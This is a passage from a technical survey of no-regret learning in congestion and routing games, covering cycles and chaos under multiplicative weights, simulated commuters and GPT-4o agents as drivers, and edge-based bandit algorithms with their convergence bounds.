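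On a chain with two or more stages, the resting states are not isolated, because many different mixes of whole paths lead a player to take each upper link with probability 3/4. The potential still falls, but the theorem no longer guarantees that play settles at a single equilibrium. The step size also has to shrink as paths get longer. With three players, a path through 30 stages can cost 90, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1/90.

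The theorem gives no rate of convergence either. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an exact equilibrium is CLS-complete, so a fast rate for every network is unlikely.

### A cycle with two players and two links

The exponential version has no such guarantee. In the counterexample of Palaiopanos and colleagues, two players each choose between two links, and a link's cost is half its load. A player alone on a link has a cost of 0.5, and two players sharing a link have a cost of 1 each. The step size is $\varepsilon=1-e^{-10}$, so one extra unit of cost divides a link's weight by about 22,000.

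If both players take the first link with probability $x$, then in the next round both take it with probability

$$H(x)=\frac{x}{x+(1-x)\,e^{10x-5}}.$$

The table gives each player's probability of taking the first link over several rounds, calculated from the two update rules.

| Round | Exponential, both start at 0.40 | Exponential, starting at 0.40 and 0.41 | Linear, both start at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
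| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 and 0.410 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.621 and 0.654 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.260 and 0.360 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.760 | 0.588 and 0.861 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.190 | 0.037 and 0.719 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.839 | 0.004 and 0.996 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.149 | 0.000 and 1.000 | 0.500 |

In the first case, the players' probabilities approach a cycle between 0.145 and 0.855. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that this happens from almost every starting point at which both players have the same probability. In the cycle, both players take the same link about three quarters of the time, and each has an expected cost of 0.88, compared with 0.75 at the mixed equilibrium and 0.5 if each had a link to themselves.

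The second case shows that a small difference in starting probabilities breaks the cycle. If the players' probabilities differ by one percentage point at the start, the players are on separate links almost all the time by the fifth round. Palaiopanos and colleagues acknowledge that their examples need identical starts, and they leave open whether the same behaviour can arise from general starts in larger games.

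The cycle in this example also requires an extreme step size, an $\varepsilon$ above 0.9996. With smaller steps, even identical players settle at the mixed equilibrium.

In a second example, the links cost 0.25 and 0.35 times their load, $\varepsilon$ is $1-e^{-40}$, and both players take the first link with probability 0.75 at the mixed equilibrium. If both start by taking the first link with probability 0.4, that probability falls to 0.242 after three rounds, whereas if both start at 0.5, it rises to 0.997. Some starting probability between 0.4 and 0.5 must therefore return exactly to itself after three rounds.

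This makes the process chaotic, by a theorem that Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975. The process has cycles of every length, and there are uncountably many starting points such that the trajectories from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart.

### How more traffic causes cycles

Identical starts are less of a restriction when there are many small travellers. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, study non-atomic traffic on two links under the exponential rule. A total demand of $N$ is divided between the links, with a share $x$ on the first. The links cost $\alpha Nx$ and $\beta N(1-x)$. Two numbers then determine the dynamics:

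$$a=(\alpha+\beta)\,N\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad b=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The first combines demand, the slopes of the costs and the step size, and the second is the first link's share at equilibrium. The rule is easiest to follow in terms of log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}}=\ln\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}-a\,(x_t-b).$$

Suppose the equilibrium is an even split, $a$ is 8, and 60 per cent of the traffic uses the first link today. Tomorrow about 40 per cent will, so the error changes sign and stays almost the same size. With a smaller $a$ the swings die out, and with a larger $a$ small swings grow. For a general equilibrium share, stability is lost when

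$$a>\frac{2}{b(1-b)}.$$

If the split is even, traffic converges from every mixed start when $a$ is at most 8, and almost always approaches a cycle of length two when $a$ is larger. The earlier two-player cycle is the case $a=10$. If the split is uneven, the threshold is higher (about 9.5 for a 70–30 split), but the system becomes chaotic with enough traffic. Simulations of the 70–30 case show cycles of length two, then four, then chaos as traffic grows. The chaotic two-player example is the case $a=24$, $b=0.75$.

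The travellers can start with different probabilities. They all see the same delays, so the rule shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount and the differences between travellers don't grow. In the two-player game, the differences grow because each player responds to the other's choices.

Small steps can reach the threshold if demand is large. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and two links whose delays equal their loads, the equilibrium becomes unstable above about 398 units of traffic. But large demand has this effect only because both links slow down as traffic grows. On one stage of the two-link chain, the lower link's delay is always 2.5. Linearising the rule around equilibrium shows that if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.55, no amount of extra traffic makes the equilibrium there unstable.

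Chotibut and colleagues prove that the share of traffic on each link, averaged over time, converges to its equilibrium value even when traffic cycles or is chaotic. By the log-odds equation, the total change in the log-odds is $-a$ times the sum of the errors $x_t-b$. The share stays away from 0 and 1, so the log-odds stay bounded. The sum of the errors is therefore bounded too, and the average error tends to zero.

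The average cost does not return to its equilibrium value. In this model the equilibrium flow also has the lowest possible total cost, and the average cost relative to that minimum is

$$1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{b(1-b)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the long-run variance of the first link's share. For an even split, this formula gives the following costs:

| $a$ | Long-run share on the first link | Average cost relative to the minimum |
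|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | alternates between 14.5% and 85.5% | 1.50 |
| 20 | alternates between 0.7% and 99.3% | 1.97 |

As $a$ grows, the ratio approaches 2, its worst possible value, and on any given day nearly everyone takes the same link. A planner who looked only at average traffic counts would see a perfect equilibrium. But average regret is proportional to the same variance and does not vanish, so the low-regret theorems in the previous section do not apply.

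Chotibut and colleagues extend their results to more than two paths, polynomial costs, travellers with different step sizes, and atomic games with many players.

### What shrinking steps cost

One remedy is for travellers to react less strongly as they gain experience. Krichene and colleagues proved convergence for suitable shrinking step sizes, but it may take very long. Suppose 400 units of traffic use two links whose delays equal their loads, and the step size in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$. Then $a$ falls below 8 only after about 10,000 rounds, or 27 years of daily trips. With twice the traffic, it takes about four times as long.

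Chotibut and colleagues likewise note that the full-feedback regret bound for multiplicative weights grows with the highest possible path cost, which in their model is proportional to the amount of traffic. Papers often rescale costs to lie between 0 and 1, which makes the bound look small, but one unit of regret is then the delay if everyone in the city took the same road. They also cite simulations of 20 wireless devices choosing among three networks, in which multiplicative weights and its bandit version failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules.

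If demand grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$, traffic can stay chaotic forever despite the shrinking steps. However, demand would have to grow tenfold between day 100 and day 10,000, which is much faster than most cities grow.

The delay comes partly from a step-size schedule that ignores how much traffic there is. When the equilibrium is an even split and $a=4$, the rule cuts the first link's share of traffic from 60 per cent to 50.1 per cent in a single round. Travellers who knew the demand and the slopes of the costs could choose a step size that gives $a=4$ and converge almost at once. Real drivers don't know these numbers, and a step size that suits one pair of links may be far too large or too small for another part of the network.

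### Unstable equilibria and bad outcomes

If learning avoids some equilibria, results about the worst equilibrium may have little bearing on what learners do. The usual measure of how bad the worst equilibrium is is the price of anarchy, its total cost divided by the lowest possible total cost. This ratio is at most 5/2 for atomic congestion games in which every cost is a non-negative constant plus a non-negative multiple of the load. Piliouras and colleagues argue that the equilibria that reach this limit are unstable, and that guarantees based on them are misleading.

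One of their cases is a three-player game by George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias. Each player can use either a pair of resources or a different set of three, and a resource's cost to each user is the number of players using it. If everyone uses their pair, each player has a cost of 2. If everyone uses their set of three, each has a cost of 5, and a player who switched alone would still have a cost of 5, so this is an equilibrium with 5/2 times the lowest cost. But once one player has switched, switching too would lower each other player's cost by 2. This equilibrium has the highest potential in the game, 12, compared with 6 when everyone uses their pair, so learning rules that steadily lower the potential move away from it.

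The argument is convincing for this game, but it depends on the exact tie. Piliouras and colleagues show that the standard worst-case examples are built with such ties. They argue that if a small change in costs made the bad equilibrium strict, very few starting points would lead to it.

Other inefficient equilibria are stable. In each pure equilibrium of the two-stage chain, any player who changes a link raises their own cost by 0.5, so players who start nearby and take small steps return to the equilibrium. Its total cost is 13, although 12 is possible. Instability therefore removes some of the worst equilibria but does not make learning efficient in general.

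Piliouras and colleagues also show that learning can do worse than any equilibrium. They prove that non-atomic traffic can become chaotic under two other standard rules, projected gradient descent and a form of follow-the-regularised-leader. If delays grow like the load to the power $p$, the average delay can reach $2^p$ times the minimum (16 times for $p=4$), while the price of anarchy grows only like $p/\ln p$. We would expect a factor of $2^p$ if all traffic crowds onto one of two identical links, since that link then carries twice its load under an even split.

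As with multiplicative weights, this requires steps that are large relative to the delays. Piliouras and colleagues accept that traffic converges if travellers scale their steps down by the highest possible congestion, but object that such travellers would hardly respond to delays. How strongly real travellers respond has to be measured, because neither the convergence theorems nor the chaos theorems determine it.

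### Simulated commuters

The theorems above assume that players know the expected cost of every path. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates commuters who know only the costs of their own trips. Each commuter uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of every route's value and updates the estimate for the chosen route after each trip. Commuters usually take the route with the best estimate but sometimes choose one at random, less often as time goes on. Each experiment has 200 commuters, half from each of two starting points, runs for 10,000 steps and is repeated 40 times.

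The first network is a version of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's journey longer at equilibrium. The new road raises the total equilibrium cost from 300 to 400, although 300 is still possible. When all commuters learned at the same rate, they settled away from equilibrium at a lower total cost, between 300 and 400.

Michailidis and colleagues then gave the two groups different learning rates, with ratios of up to five to one and a fixed average of 0.2. The total cost stayed about the same, but after the new road opened, the faster learners had persistently shorter journeys.

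The second network is a simplified Amsterdam metro at three stages of expansion, where each commuter has one to three routes. The total cost at equilibrium, which is also the lowest possible, is 9,700 before the North–South line, 7,349 with it, and 6,648 with a hypothetical further link. When all commuters learned at the same rate, total cost eventually reached this minimum after a long period well above it. When their rates differed, total cost still reached the minimum in the first two stages, though sometimes only after thousands of steps. In the third stage, it stayed above the minimum for some ratios of learning rates.

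Michailidis and colleagues interpret reaching the minimum total cost as convergence to equilibrium, but it is weak evidence of convergence. In the second stage, when commuters from the east learned faster, those from the west ended up with longer journeys than at equilibrium, even though the total cost was at its minimum. A direct test would measure how much each commuter could shorten their journey by switching routes.

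### Language models as drivers

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, play two routing games for 40 rounds each. The games copy a laboratory experiment with 18 human subjects by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues. Game A has two routes, each with a cost of 210 plus 10 per user. At a pure equilibrium, nine agents take each route and each agent's cost is 300. Game B adds a zero-cost bridge between the routes. At equilibrium, every agent crosses the bridge and each agent's cost rises to 360.

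The prompts described the network and its costs, and Goodyear and colleagues varied how the prompts presented past rounds. Each agent saw either the full conversation or a summary, either its payoffs or its regret (how much better the best route would have been in that round), and either everyone's choices or only its own.

In Game A, the average number of agents on each route was close to nine for most formats. But with full conversations, only about 15 per cent of agents took the less popular route in each round, compared with about 40 per cent with summaries. Agents given the full conversation often crowded onto one route and then the other, so their averages looked like an equilibrium even though individual rounds did not, as in the cycles of Chotibut and colleagues.

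In Game B, the history format changed even the averages:

| Players | Average number out of 18 using the bridge |
|---|---|
| Language model: full conversation, payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 |
| Language model: summary, payoffs, own choices | 15.9 |
| Language model: summary, regret, own choices | 17.7 |
| Multiplicative weights with full feedback | 13.9 |
| Bandit version of multiplicative weights | 13.8 |
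| Human subjects | 14.8 |
| Equilibrium | 18 |

Goodyear and colleagues found that the agents were generally closest to equilibrium when they were given summaries, regret and only their own choices. This does not show that language models learn faster than multiplicative weights. In Game B, the bridge is never worse than either of the other routes. An agent can work this out before the first round from the costs in the prompt, but the two algorithms have to learn it from payoffs. The averages also include the early rounds, when the algorithms were still learning.

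## Choosing paths while keeping one number per edge

A player on the 30-stage chain can choose among a billion paths while storing only 60 numbers, one for each link. Each number can be either a running total of the link's costs, from which the player works out probabilities, or the probability of using the link. Either way, the player still draws a complete path before setting out.

### The path polytope

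Let $x_e$ be the probability that a player's path contains edge $e$. The vector of these probabilities is the player's edge flow. Every path leaves the source $s$ once, enters the destination $d$ once, and leaves any other node as often as it enters it. The edge flow therefore satisfies

$$\sum_{e\text{ out of }s}x_e=1,\qquad \sum_{e\text{ into }d}x_e=1,\qquad \sum_{e\text{ into }v}x_e=\sum_{e\text{ out of }v}x_e\ \text{ for every other node }v.$$

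The vectors with entries between 0 and 1 that satisfy these equations form the path polytope. On the chain, the equations require only that the two probabilities in each stage add up to 1.

Different mixed strategies can have the same edge flow. On the two-stage chain, a player who chooses upper–upper or lower–lower with equal probability uses each edge half the time, and so does a player who chooses upper–lower or lower–upper with equal probability. Both strategies give every player the same expected costs, because players draw their paths independently and costs add up over edges. If only expected costs matter, a player needs to store only the edge flow.

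Panageas and colleagues prove that on a DAG, the corners of this polytope are exactly the paths. A corner is a point that is not a weighted average of two other points of the polytope. Each path is a vector of zeros and ones, and no such vector is a weighted average of two other vectors with entries between 0 and 1, so every path is a corner.

For the converse, suppose some entry of $x$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Start at the edge with the smallest positive flow, $x_{\min}$, and follow edges with positive flow forwards to the destination and backwards to the source. The flow equations always supply a next edge, and the walk must end because the graph has no cycles. The result is a path $p$ on which every edge carries at least $x_{\min}$, and

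$$x=x_{\min}\,p+(1-x_{\min})\,\frac{x-x_{\min}\,p}{1-x_{\min}}.$$

The fraction also satisfies the flow equations, so $x$ is an average of two other points and not a corner.

In a graph with cycles, a path plus a separate loop also satisfies the equations, so some corners are not paths. Most of the methods below therefore run efficiently on DAGs but not on every road network.

### Exponential weights without a list of paths

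The exponential rule from the previous section gives each path a weight that falls as its total cost grows. If $L_e$ is the total cost of edge $e$ so far and $w_e=\exp(-\eta L_e)$, the weight of a path is the product of the $w_e$ along it. Dividing a path's weight by the sum of all path weights gives its probability, but that sum may have a billion terms.

Takimoto and Warmuth (2003), in *Path Kernels and Multiplicative Updates*, showed how to run such updates with one factor per edge. The sum can be computed backwards from the destination. Set $Z(d)=1$, and for every other node $v$ let

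$$Z(v)=\sum_{e:\,v\to u}w_e\,Z(u).$$

$Z(v)$ is the total weight of all paths from $v$ to the destination. To draw a path, the player starts at the source $s$ and picks each edge $e$ from $v$ to $u$ with probability $w_eZ(u)/Z(v)$. Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels the intermediate $Z$ values and leaves the path's weight divided by $Z(s)$, which is its probability under the rule.

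A three-stage chain with two edges per stage has eight paths but only six weights, one per edge. In this example, each unit of cost halves an edge's weight, and the running cost totals after two rounds are as follows.

| Stage | Upper total, weight | Lower total, weight | $Z$ at the start of the stage | Probability of upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6, 1/64 | 5, 1/32 | 3/64 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 5, 1/32 | 5, 1/32 | 3/1,024 | 1/2 |
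| 1 | 4, 1/16 | 5, 1/32 | 9/32,768 | 2/3 |

The path upper–upper–lower has probability $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac29$. Listing all eight paths gives the same answer, because this path has weight $2/32{,}768$ and the eight weights add up to $9/32{,}768$.

On the chain, the choice at each stage is independent of the others, so a player could have compared the two links of each stage directly. This no longer works if a bypass runs from the start of the first stage to the start of the third. Suppose the bypass's total cost so far is 9, so its weight is 1/512. This is only 1/32 of the weight of the first upper link, but the bypass replaces two links. The backward sum accounts for this, so $Z(s)$ rises to $12/32{,}768$ and the player takes the bypass with probability 1/4.

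If all the weights are 1, $Z(s)$ is the number of paths. In a graph with cycles, the same calculation for non-repeating paths would therefore count those paths, which is a #P-complete problem.

This method is a different way to compute the same probabilities, so all the earlier results about the exponential rule still apply, including the cycles and chaos that large steps can cause.

### Frank–Wolfe with exploration

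A player with limited feedback doesn't know the running total for every edge and has to estimate the totals. Cui and colleagues gave the first method of this kind that needs only polynomially many rounds in the number of players and edges. Earlier bounds for potential games grew at least linearly with the number of strategies.

Their method and the next two use the expected value of Rosenthal's potential, written as a function of all players' edge flows. Its derivative with respect to $x_{i,e}$ is the expected cost of edge $e$ to player $i$. Each player can therefore estimate their part of the gradient by estimating their own edge costs, without knowing what anyone else did.

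The Frank–Wolfe method is a standard way to descend on a polytope. In each step it finds the corner that is best according to the current slope and moves part of the way towards it. Here that corner is a path $\hat p_i$ with the lowest estimated cost, and the basic update is

$$x_i\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,x_i+\eta\,\hat p_i.$$

The players also make exploratory trips. Under bandit feedback, Cui and colleagues choose these trips using a G-optimal design, which spreads them so that the least certain path estimate is as accurate as possible.

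With $n$ players, $m$ edges and edge costs between 0 and 1, the Nash regret after $T$ rounds is of order $n^2m^{3/2}T^{5/6}$ under semi-bandit feedback and $n^2m^2T^{5/6}$ under bandit feedback. The most any player could gain by deviating, averaged over rounds, is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ after about $n^{12}m^9/\varepsilon^6$ rounds with semi-bandit feedback and $n^{12}m^{12}/\varepsilon^6$ rounds with bandit feedback.

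Neither bound contains the number of paths. But Panageas and colleagues point out that each update takes time and memory proportional to that number, so players on the 30-stage chain would still have to process a billion entries per update, even though they would need less experience. The method also has no proven regret guarantee for a player whose opponents use a different method. Cui and colleagues left open whether one rule could achieve both low regret and convergence to equilibrium.

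### Gradient descent on edge flows

Panageas and colleagues answered this question for semi-bandit feedback, with a rule that also runs in polynomial time on DAGs. In each round, the player estimates the cost of every edge by

$$\hat c_e=\begin{cases}c_e/x_e&\text{if the player used }e,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An edge that costs 2 and that the player uses a quarter of the time gets an estimate of 8 in a quarter of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages to 2. The player then moves against the estimated costs and returns to the nearest permitted edge flow:

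$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{t+1}\big[x^t-\gamma_t\,\hat c^{\,t}\big].$$

Here $\Pi_{t+1}$ is the projection onto the part of the path polytope in which every usable edge has probability at least $\mu_{t+1}$. Without this lower limit, the estimates for rarely used edges could be arbitrarily large. In the basic version, $\gamma_t=t^{-3/5}$ and $\mu_t$ shrinks like $t^{-1/5}$, so the permitted region grows towards the whole polytope.

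Suppose that on one stage of the chain a player takes each link half the time, the upper link would cost 2 today and the lower link 2.5, and $\gamma=0.02$. If the player goes up, the estimated costs are 4 for the upper link and 0 for the lower, and the probability of going up falls to 0.46. If the player goes down, the estimates are 0 and 5, and the probability of going up rises to 0.55. Using a link always makes the player less likely to use it next time, even if it was the cheaper one. But on average the probability of going up rises to 0.505, which favors the cheaper link.

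The player still needs a path to travel, and must draw it with the right probability for every edge. A theorem by Constantin Carathéodory guarantees that some mixture of at most $m+1$ paths has any given edge flow. On a DAG, the player can find one as follows:

1. Find the edge with the smallest positive flow.
2. Find a path through it that uses only edges with positive flow.
3. Give the path that probability, subtract it from every edge on the path, and repeat until nothing is left.

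Each repetition reduces the flow on at least one edge to zero, so there are at most $m$ repetitions. In the exponential-weights example, the upper edges have probabilities 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3. One possible run gives lower–upper–upper a probability of 1/3, upper–upper–lower 1/6, and upper–lower–lower 1/2. These three paths replace the eight in the original mixture, and every edge is as likely to be used as before.

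When every player uses the rule, their updates together amount to noisy gradient descent on the potential. The potential is not convex, so the descent may not reach its minimum. But a point is a Nash equilibrium if no player can lower the potential, to first order, by changing only their own strategy, and it is an approximate equilibrium if this is nearly true.

Panageas and colleagues prove that a player's regret is of order $m^2T^{4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the others do. If everyone uses the rule, the largest gain any player could get by deviating, averaged over rounds, is at most $\varepsilon$ after about $n^{6.5}m^7/\varepsilon^5$ rounds. This bound requires all players to know $n$ and $m$ and set their step sizes accordingly. Otherwise, the bound on the number of rounds is $n^{7.5}m^{12.5}/\varepsilon^5$. Another choice of step sizes lowers the regret to order $m^{3/2}T^{3/4}$,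 but the average deviation gain then falls only like $T^{-1/8}$.

If the average is at most $\varepsilon$, then with probability $1-\delta$, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the rounds are $\varepsilon/\delta^2$-equilibria. To bring 90 per cent of rounds within a given tolerance with probability 0.9, players therefore need an average a hundred times smaller than that tolerance, which multiplies the required number of rounds by $10^{10}$.

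Panageas and colleagues tested the rule on a chain of 19 nodes with two links between each pair of neighboring nodes, which has hundreds of thousands of paths. The deviation gain, as a fraction of a player's cost, fell roughly like $t^{-1/2}$, much faster than the $t^{-1/5}$ in the theorem. It was also small in the last round, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Learning from the total alone

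With bandit feedback, a player can never find out what each edge costs. If both links in the first stage cost one unit more and both in the second stage cost one unit less, no path's total cost would change. The player can still learn the cost of every path by trying only a few of them.

On the two-stage chain, adding the links of lower–upper and upper–lower, then removing those of upper–upper, gives the links of lower–lower. If those three paths cost 4.5, 4.5 and 4, lower–lower costs 4.5 + 4.5 − 4 = 5. Dadi and colleagues build their method on sets of paths like these three, called barycentric spanners, which Baruch Awerbuch and Robert Kleinberg introduced in 2004. Every path in the network is a linear combination of the paths in the spanner, with coefficients between $-1$ and 1.

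The limit on the coefficients matters because costs fluctuate. The 31 trips described earlier for the 30-stage chain (one all-upper trip, then 30 trips that each change a single stage) are enough only if costs are constant. To calculate the cost of the all-lower path, the driver must add the 30 single-change measurements and subtract 29 times the all-upper measurement. If the measurements have independent errors of equal size, the error in the result is typically about 30 times the error in one measurement.

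The construction by Dadi and colleagues avoids this. On the three-stage chain it can give

$$\text{UUU},\quad\text{LUU},\quad\text{LLU},\quad\text{LLL},$$

with U for upper and L for lower. Each path keeps the detours of the one before it and adds one. The cost of ULU is then that of UUU minus LUU plus LLU, and no path needs a coefficient outside $-1$, 0 and 1. On 30 stages there are again 31 paths, but with the same measurement errors, no result has an error more than about 5.6 times as large.

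For a general DAG, the construction marks one outgoing edge as the default at every node except the source and the destination. Each remaining edge gets one spanner path, which goes through that edge and then follows defaults to the destination. To reach the edge, the path copies the beginning of the spanner path for the latest earlier non-default edge that leads to it, if there is one. The construction takes polynomial time and gives $m-|V|+2$ paths, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes. Awerbuch and Kleinberg's general method guarantees only that the coefficients stay within a limit slightly above 1.

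The players describe their edge flow as $x=B\alpha$, where the columns of $B$ are the spanner paths and $\alpha$ holds one coefficient for each. With probability $\mu$, the player takes a random spanner path. Otherwise they draw from a Carathéodory mixture that makes up the rest of the edge flow. If the path $p$ has a total cost of $\ell$, the estimate and the update are

$$\hat c=\ell\,M^{+}p,\qquad \alpha\leftarrow\Pi\big[\alpha-\gamma\,B^{\top}\hat c\,\big].$$

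The matrix $M$ contains, for each pair of edges, the probability that the player's path uses both, and $M^+$ is its pseudoinverse, which replaces the inverse when $M$ has none. On a single stage, the estimate reduces to the cost divided by the probability, as before. In general, the estimated cost of every path is right on average, even though individual entries of $\hat c$ may not be.

In their formal theorems, Dadi and colleagues bound regret by order $m^{5.5}T^{4/5}$ and the number of rounds needed to reach an average deviation gain of $\varepsilon$ by about $n^{13}m^{13}/\varepsilon^5$. Their informal summary gives different exponents, with $m^{2.8}T^{4/5}$ for regret and $n^{13.5}m^9/\varepsilon^5$ for the number of rounds. The method later became part of a joint paper by Cevher, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Convergence to Equilibrium of No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, whose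 abstract describes the number of rounds only as polynomial in $n$, $m$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

A single player who doesn't care about equilibrium can get lower regret. Dadi and colleagues list an older bandit method, GeometricHedge, with regret of order $m^{1.5}\sqrt T$, but if everyone uses it, play is only known to converge to coarse correlated equilibria. *Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* (2025) extends computational shortcuts similar to the backward sum to semi-bandit and bandit feedback, also with the goal of reaching a coarse correlated equilibrium. Such an outcome can be far from a Nash equilibrium, as the five-round cycle in an earlier section showed.

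*Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games*, by Dong, Wang and Yu, gives a variant of Frank–Wolfe for general potential games that achieves Nash regret and individual regret of order $T^{4/5}$ under bandit feedback. The method avoids projections, which can be the slow part of gradient descent on a polytope.

### Edge weights near a strict equilibrium

The other half of the joint paper is CongestEXP, a rule from *Taming the Exponential Action Set* that combines exponential weights with edge estimates. It assumes that all strategies have the same number $K$ of edges, as on the chain. Each player estimates the reward of an edge, which we can take as 1 minus its cost, by

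$$\hat y_e=1-\frac{\mathbf 1[e\text{ used}]\;c_e}{x_e},$$

adds up these estimates over time, and gives each path a probability proportional to $\exp(\eta\cdot\text{the sum of its edges' totals})$. The published formula divides by a sum over all strategies, but on a DAG the backward sum does this quickly, and a forward pass gives the probabilities $x_e$.

Under semi-bandit feedback, each player's regret is of order $Km\sqrt T$. The proof of this bound depends on the average squared size of the estimates. With edge estimates, this average is of order $Km$, or 1,800 on the 30-stage chain. If the player estimated each path separately, it could be $K^2$ times the number of paths, almost a trillion. For the tolerance used earlier, an average regret of a tenth of the highest path cost, the new bound gives about 360,000 rounds if we ignore constants, compared with 82 trillion for the path-by-path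 bandit rule.

The convergence result is about strict equilibria, in which every player would lose by switching. The pure equilibria of the chain are strict, because changing any link costs the player an extra 0.5. Suppose that near such an equilibrium every other strategy is worse by at least $\kappa$, and that the players start close enough. If they observe the expected costs of all edges, the distance between a player's strategy and the equilibrium after $t$ rounds is at most

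$$2Km\,e^{-M-\eta\kappa t},$$

where $M$ measures how close they started. This bound holds for every round from the start. If players see the actual costs of each round instead, the steps have to shrink like $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1. With high probability, the distance then falls roughly like $e^{-t^{1-\alpha}}$, apart from constants in the exponent.

The convergence result requires a strict equilibrium, players who start near it, and full feedback. *Taming the Exponential Action Set* leaves convergence under semi-bandit feedback as an open problem.

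The proof also assumes that any $K$ edges form a permitted strategy. This is false for paths, because a path can't contain two links from the same stage of the chain. I think this last condition matters least.

Without it, the number of paths replaces $Km$ in the argument. Because the bound falls exponentially, even a billion paths add only about $21/(\eta\kappa)$ rounds, since $\ln 2^{30} \approx 21$. The players would also have to start somewhat closer to the equilibrium.

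*Accelerated regularized learning in finite N-person games* (2024) describes an even faster method, which converges superlinearly to strict equilibria, including under bandit feedback. In a test on a congestion game, it approached the strict equilibrium faster than exponential weights did. However, the method is designed for finite games in general, not specifically for paths that share edges.

### A guarantee for every round

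The methods of Cui, Panageas, Dadi and their colleagues bound an average over rounds, and CongestEXP has to start near its target. In November 2026, Michou and colleagues proved a bound that holds in every round from any starting point, provided that all players share the same source and destination and every edge's cost strictly increases with load. The lower link of the chain has a constant cost, so we change this cost to 2 plus a quarter of the link's load to meet the second condition.

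They target the equilibrium in which all players use the same edge flow. On the modified chain, everyone takes each upper link with probability 0.7, and both links have an expected cost of 2.4. This equilibrium is a saddle point of the potential, like the mixed equilibrium of the original chain. If one player raises their probability by 0.1 and another lowers theirs by 0.1, the potential falls by 0.0125, so ordinary gradient descent would move away from the equilibrium.

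Michou and colleagues therefore add a penalty for disagreement,

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of all players' edge flows. With $\rho=1.5$, the same two changes add 0.03 to the penalty, more than the potential loses. If $\rho$ is large enough, the sum of potential and penalty is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. Its only minimum is then the symmetric equilibrium.

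The players can't see $\bar x$, but they can estimate it if they observe the load on each edge they use. A player's estimate for an edge is the number of other players on it divided by the player's own probability of using it, or 0 if the player doesn't use it. On average, this gives the sum of the other players' probabilities of using the edge. Each player then takes a gradient step with the penalty included, and mixes in exploration that shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$.

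The expected largest deviation gain in round $t$ is at most a constant times $t^{-1/3}$, where the constant is polynomial in the number of players and edges. Play converges to the equilibrium with probability one.

This convergence has two drawbacks. The symmetric equilibrium can be worse for everybody than a pure one. On the modified chain, each player's cost is 2.4 per stage, while at a pure equilibrium two players have a cost of 2 and the third has a cost of 2.25. The rule also works badly against players who don't follow it. Suppose two players choose between two links whose costs equal their loads, and one player always takes the first link. The other player should always take the second, but with $\rho=2$ the penalty pulls them towards their opponent's choice. They end up on the first link half the time, so their regret stays at 0.5 per round. If everyone follows the rule, regret is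 only of order $T^{2/3}$. Michou and colleagues suggest that players could monitor their regret and drop the penalty when it grows too large.

### How large the polynomials are

The table compares the guarantees, without constants and logarithmic factors. "Average" means that the tolerance applies to the deviation gain averaged over the rounds.

| Method | Feedback | Regret of one player | Rounds for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ | Rounds covered |
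|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe with exploration | Semi-bandit | none proved | $n^{12}m^9/\varepsilon^6$ | average |
| Frank–Wolfe with exploration | Bandit | none proved | $n^{12}m^{12}/\varepsilon^6$ | average |
| Gradient descent on edge flows | Semi-bandit | $m^2T^{4/5}$ | $n^{6.5}m^7/\varepsilon^5$ | average |
| Gradient descent with a spanner | Bandit | $m^{5.5}T^{4/5}$ | $n^{13}m^{13}/\varepsilon^5$ | average |
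| CongestEXP | Semi-bandit for regret, full for convergence | $Km\sqrt T$ | logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$ with expected costs, near a strict equilibrium | every round |
| Gradient descent with a penalty | Semi-bandit plus loads | $T^{2/3}$ if all follow it | polynomial in $n$ and $m$, times $1/\varepsilon^3$ | every round, in expectation |

For three players on the 30-stage chain, $n=3$ and $m=60$. Scale the costs so that no link costs more than 1, and let the tolerance be 3, a tenth of the highest possible path cost. With all constants set to 1, the formulas give:

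| Method | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe, semi-bandit | $7\times10^{18}$ |
| Frank–Wolfe, bandit | $2\times10^{24}$ |
| Gradient descent on edge flows, players know $n$ and $m$ | $1.5\times10^{13}$ |
| Gradient descent on edge flows, players don't | $3\times10^{23}$ |
| Gradient descent with a spanner | $9\times10^{26}$ |

At one trip a day, even the smallest of these numbers is about 40 billion years. Michou and colleagues publish their constants, so their bound can be calculated without that simplification. With $\rho=1.5$, the same relative tolerance and exploration that uses both links equally, their bound for the modified chain is about six billion rounds.

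A polynomial bound can be larger than an exponential one at realistic sizes. Cui and colleagues list an older method, independent projected policy gradient, which treats every path as a separate action and needs about $Nnm/\varepsilon^6$ rounds for $N$ paths. With constants again set to 1, that is about 270 million rounds on the 30-stage chain, far fewer than any of the polynomial formulas in the second table gives. With three players and a tolerance of a tenth of the highest path cost, gradient descent on edge flows has the smaller bound only at 52 or more stages.

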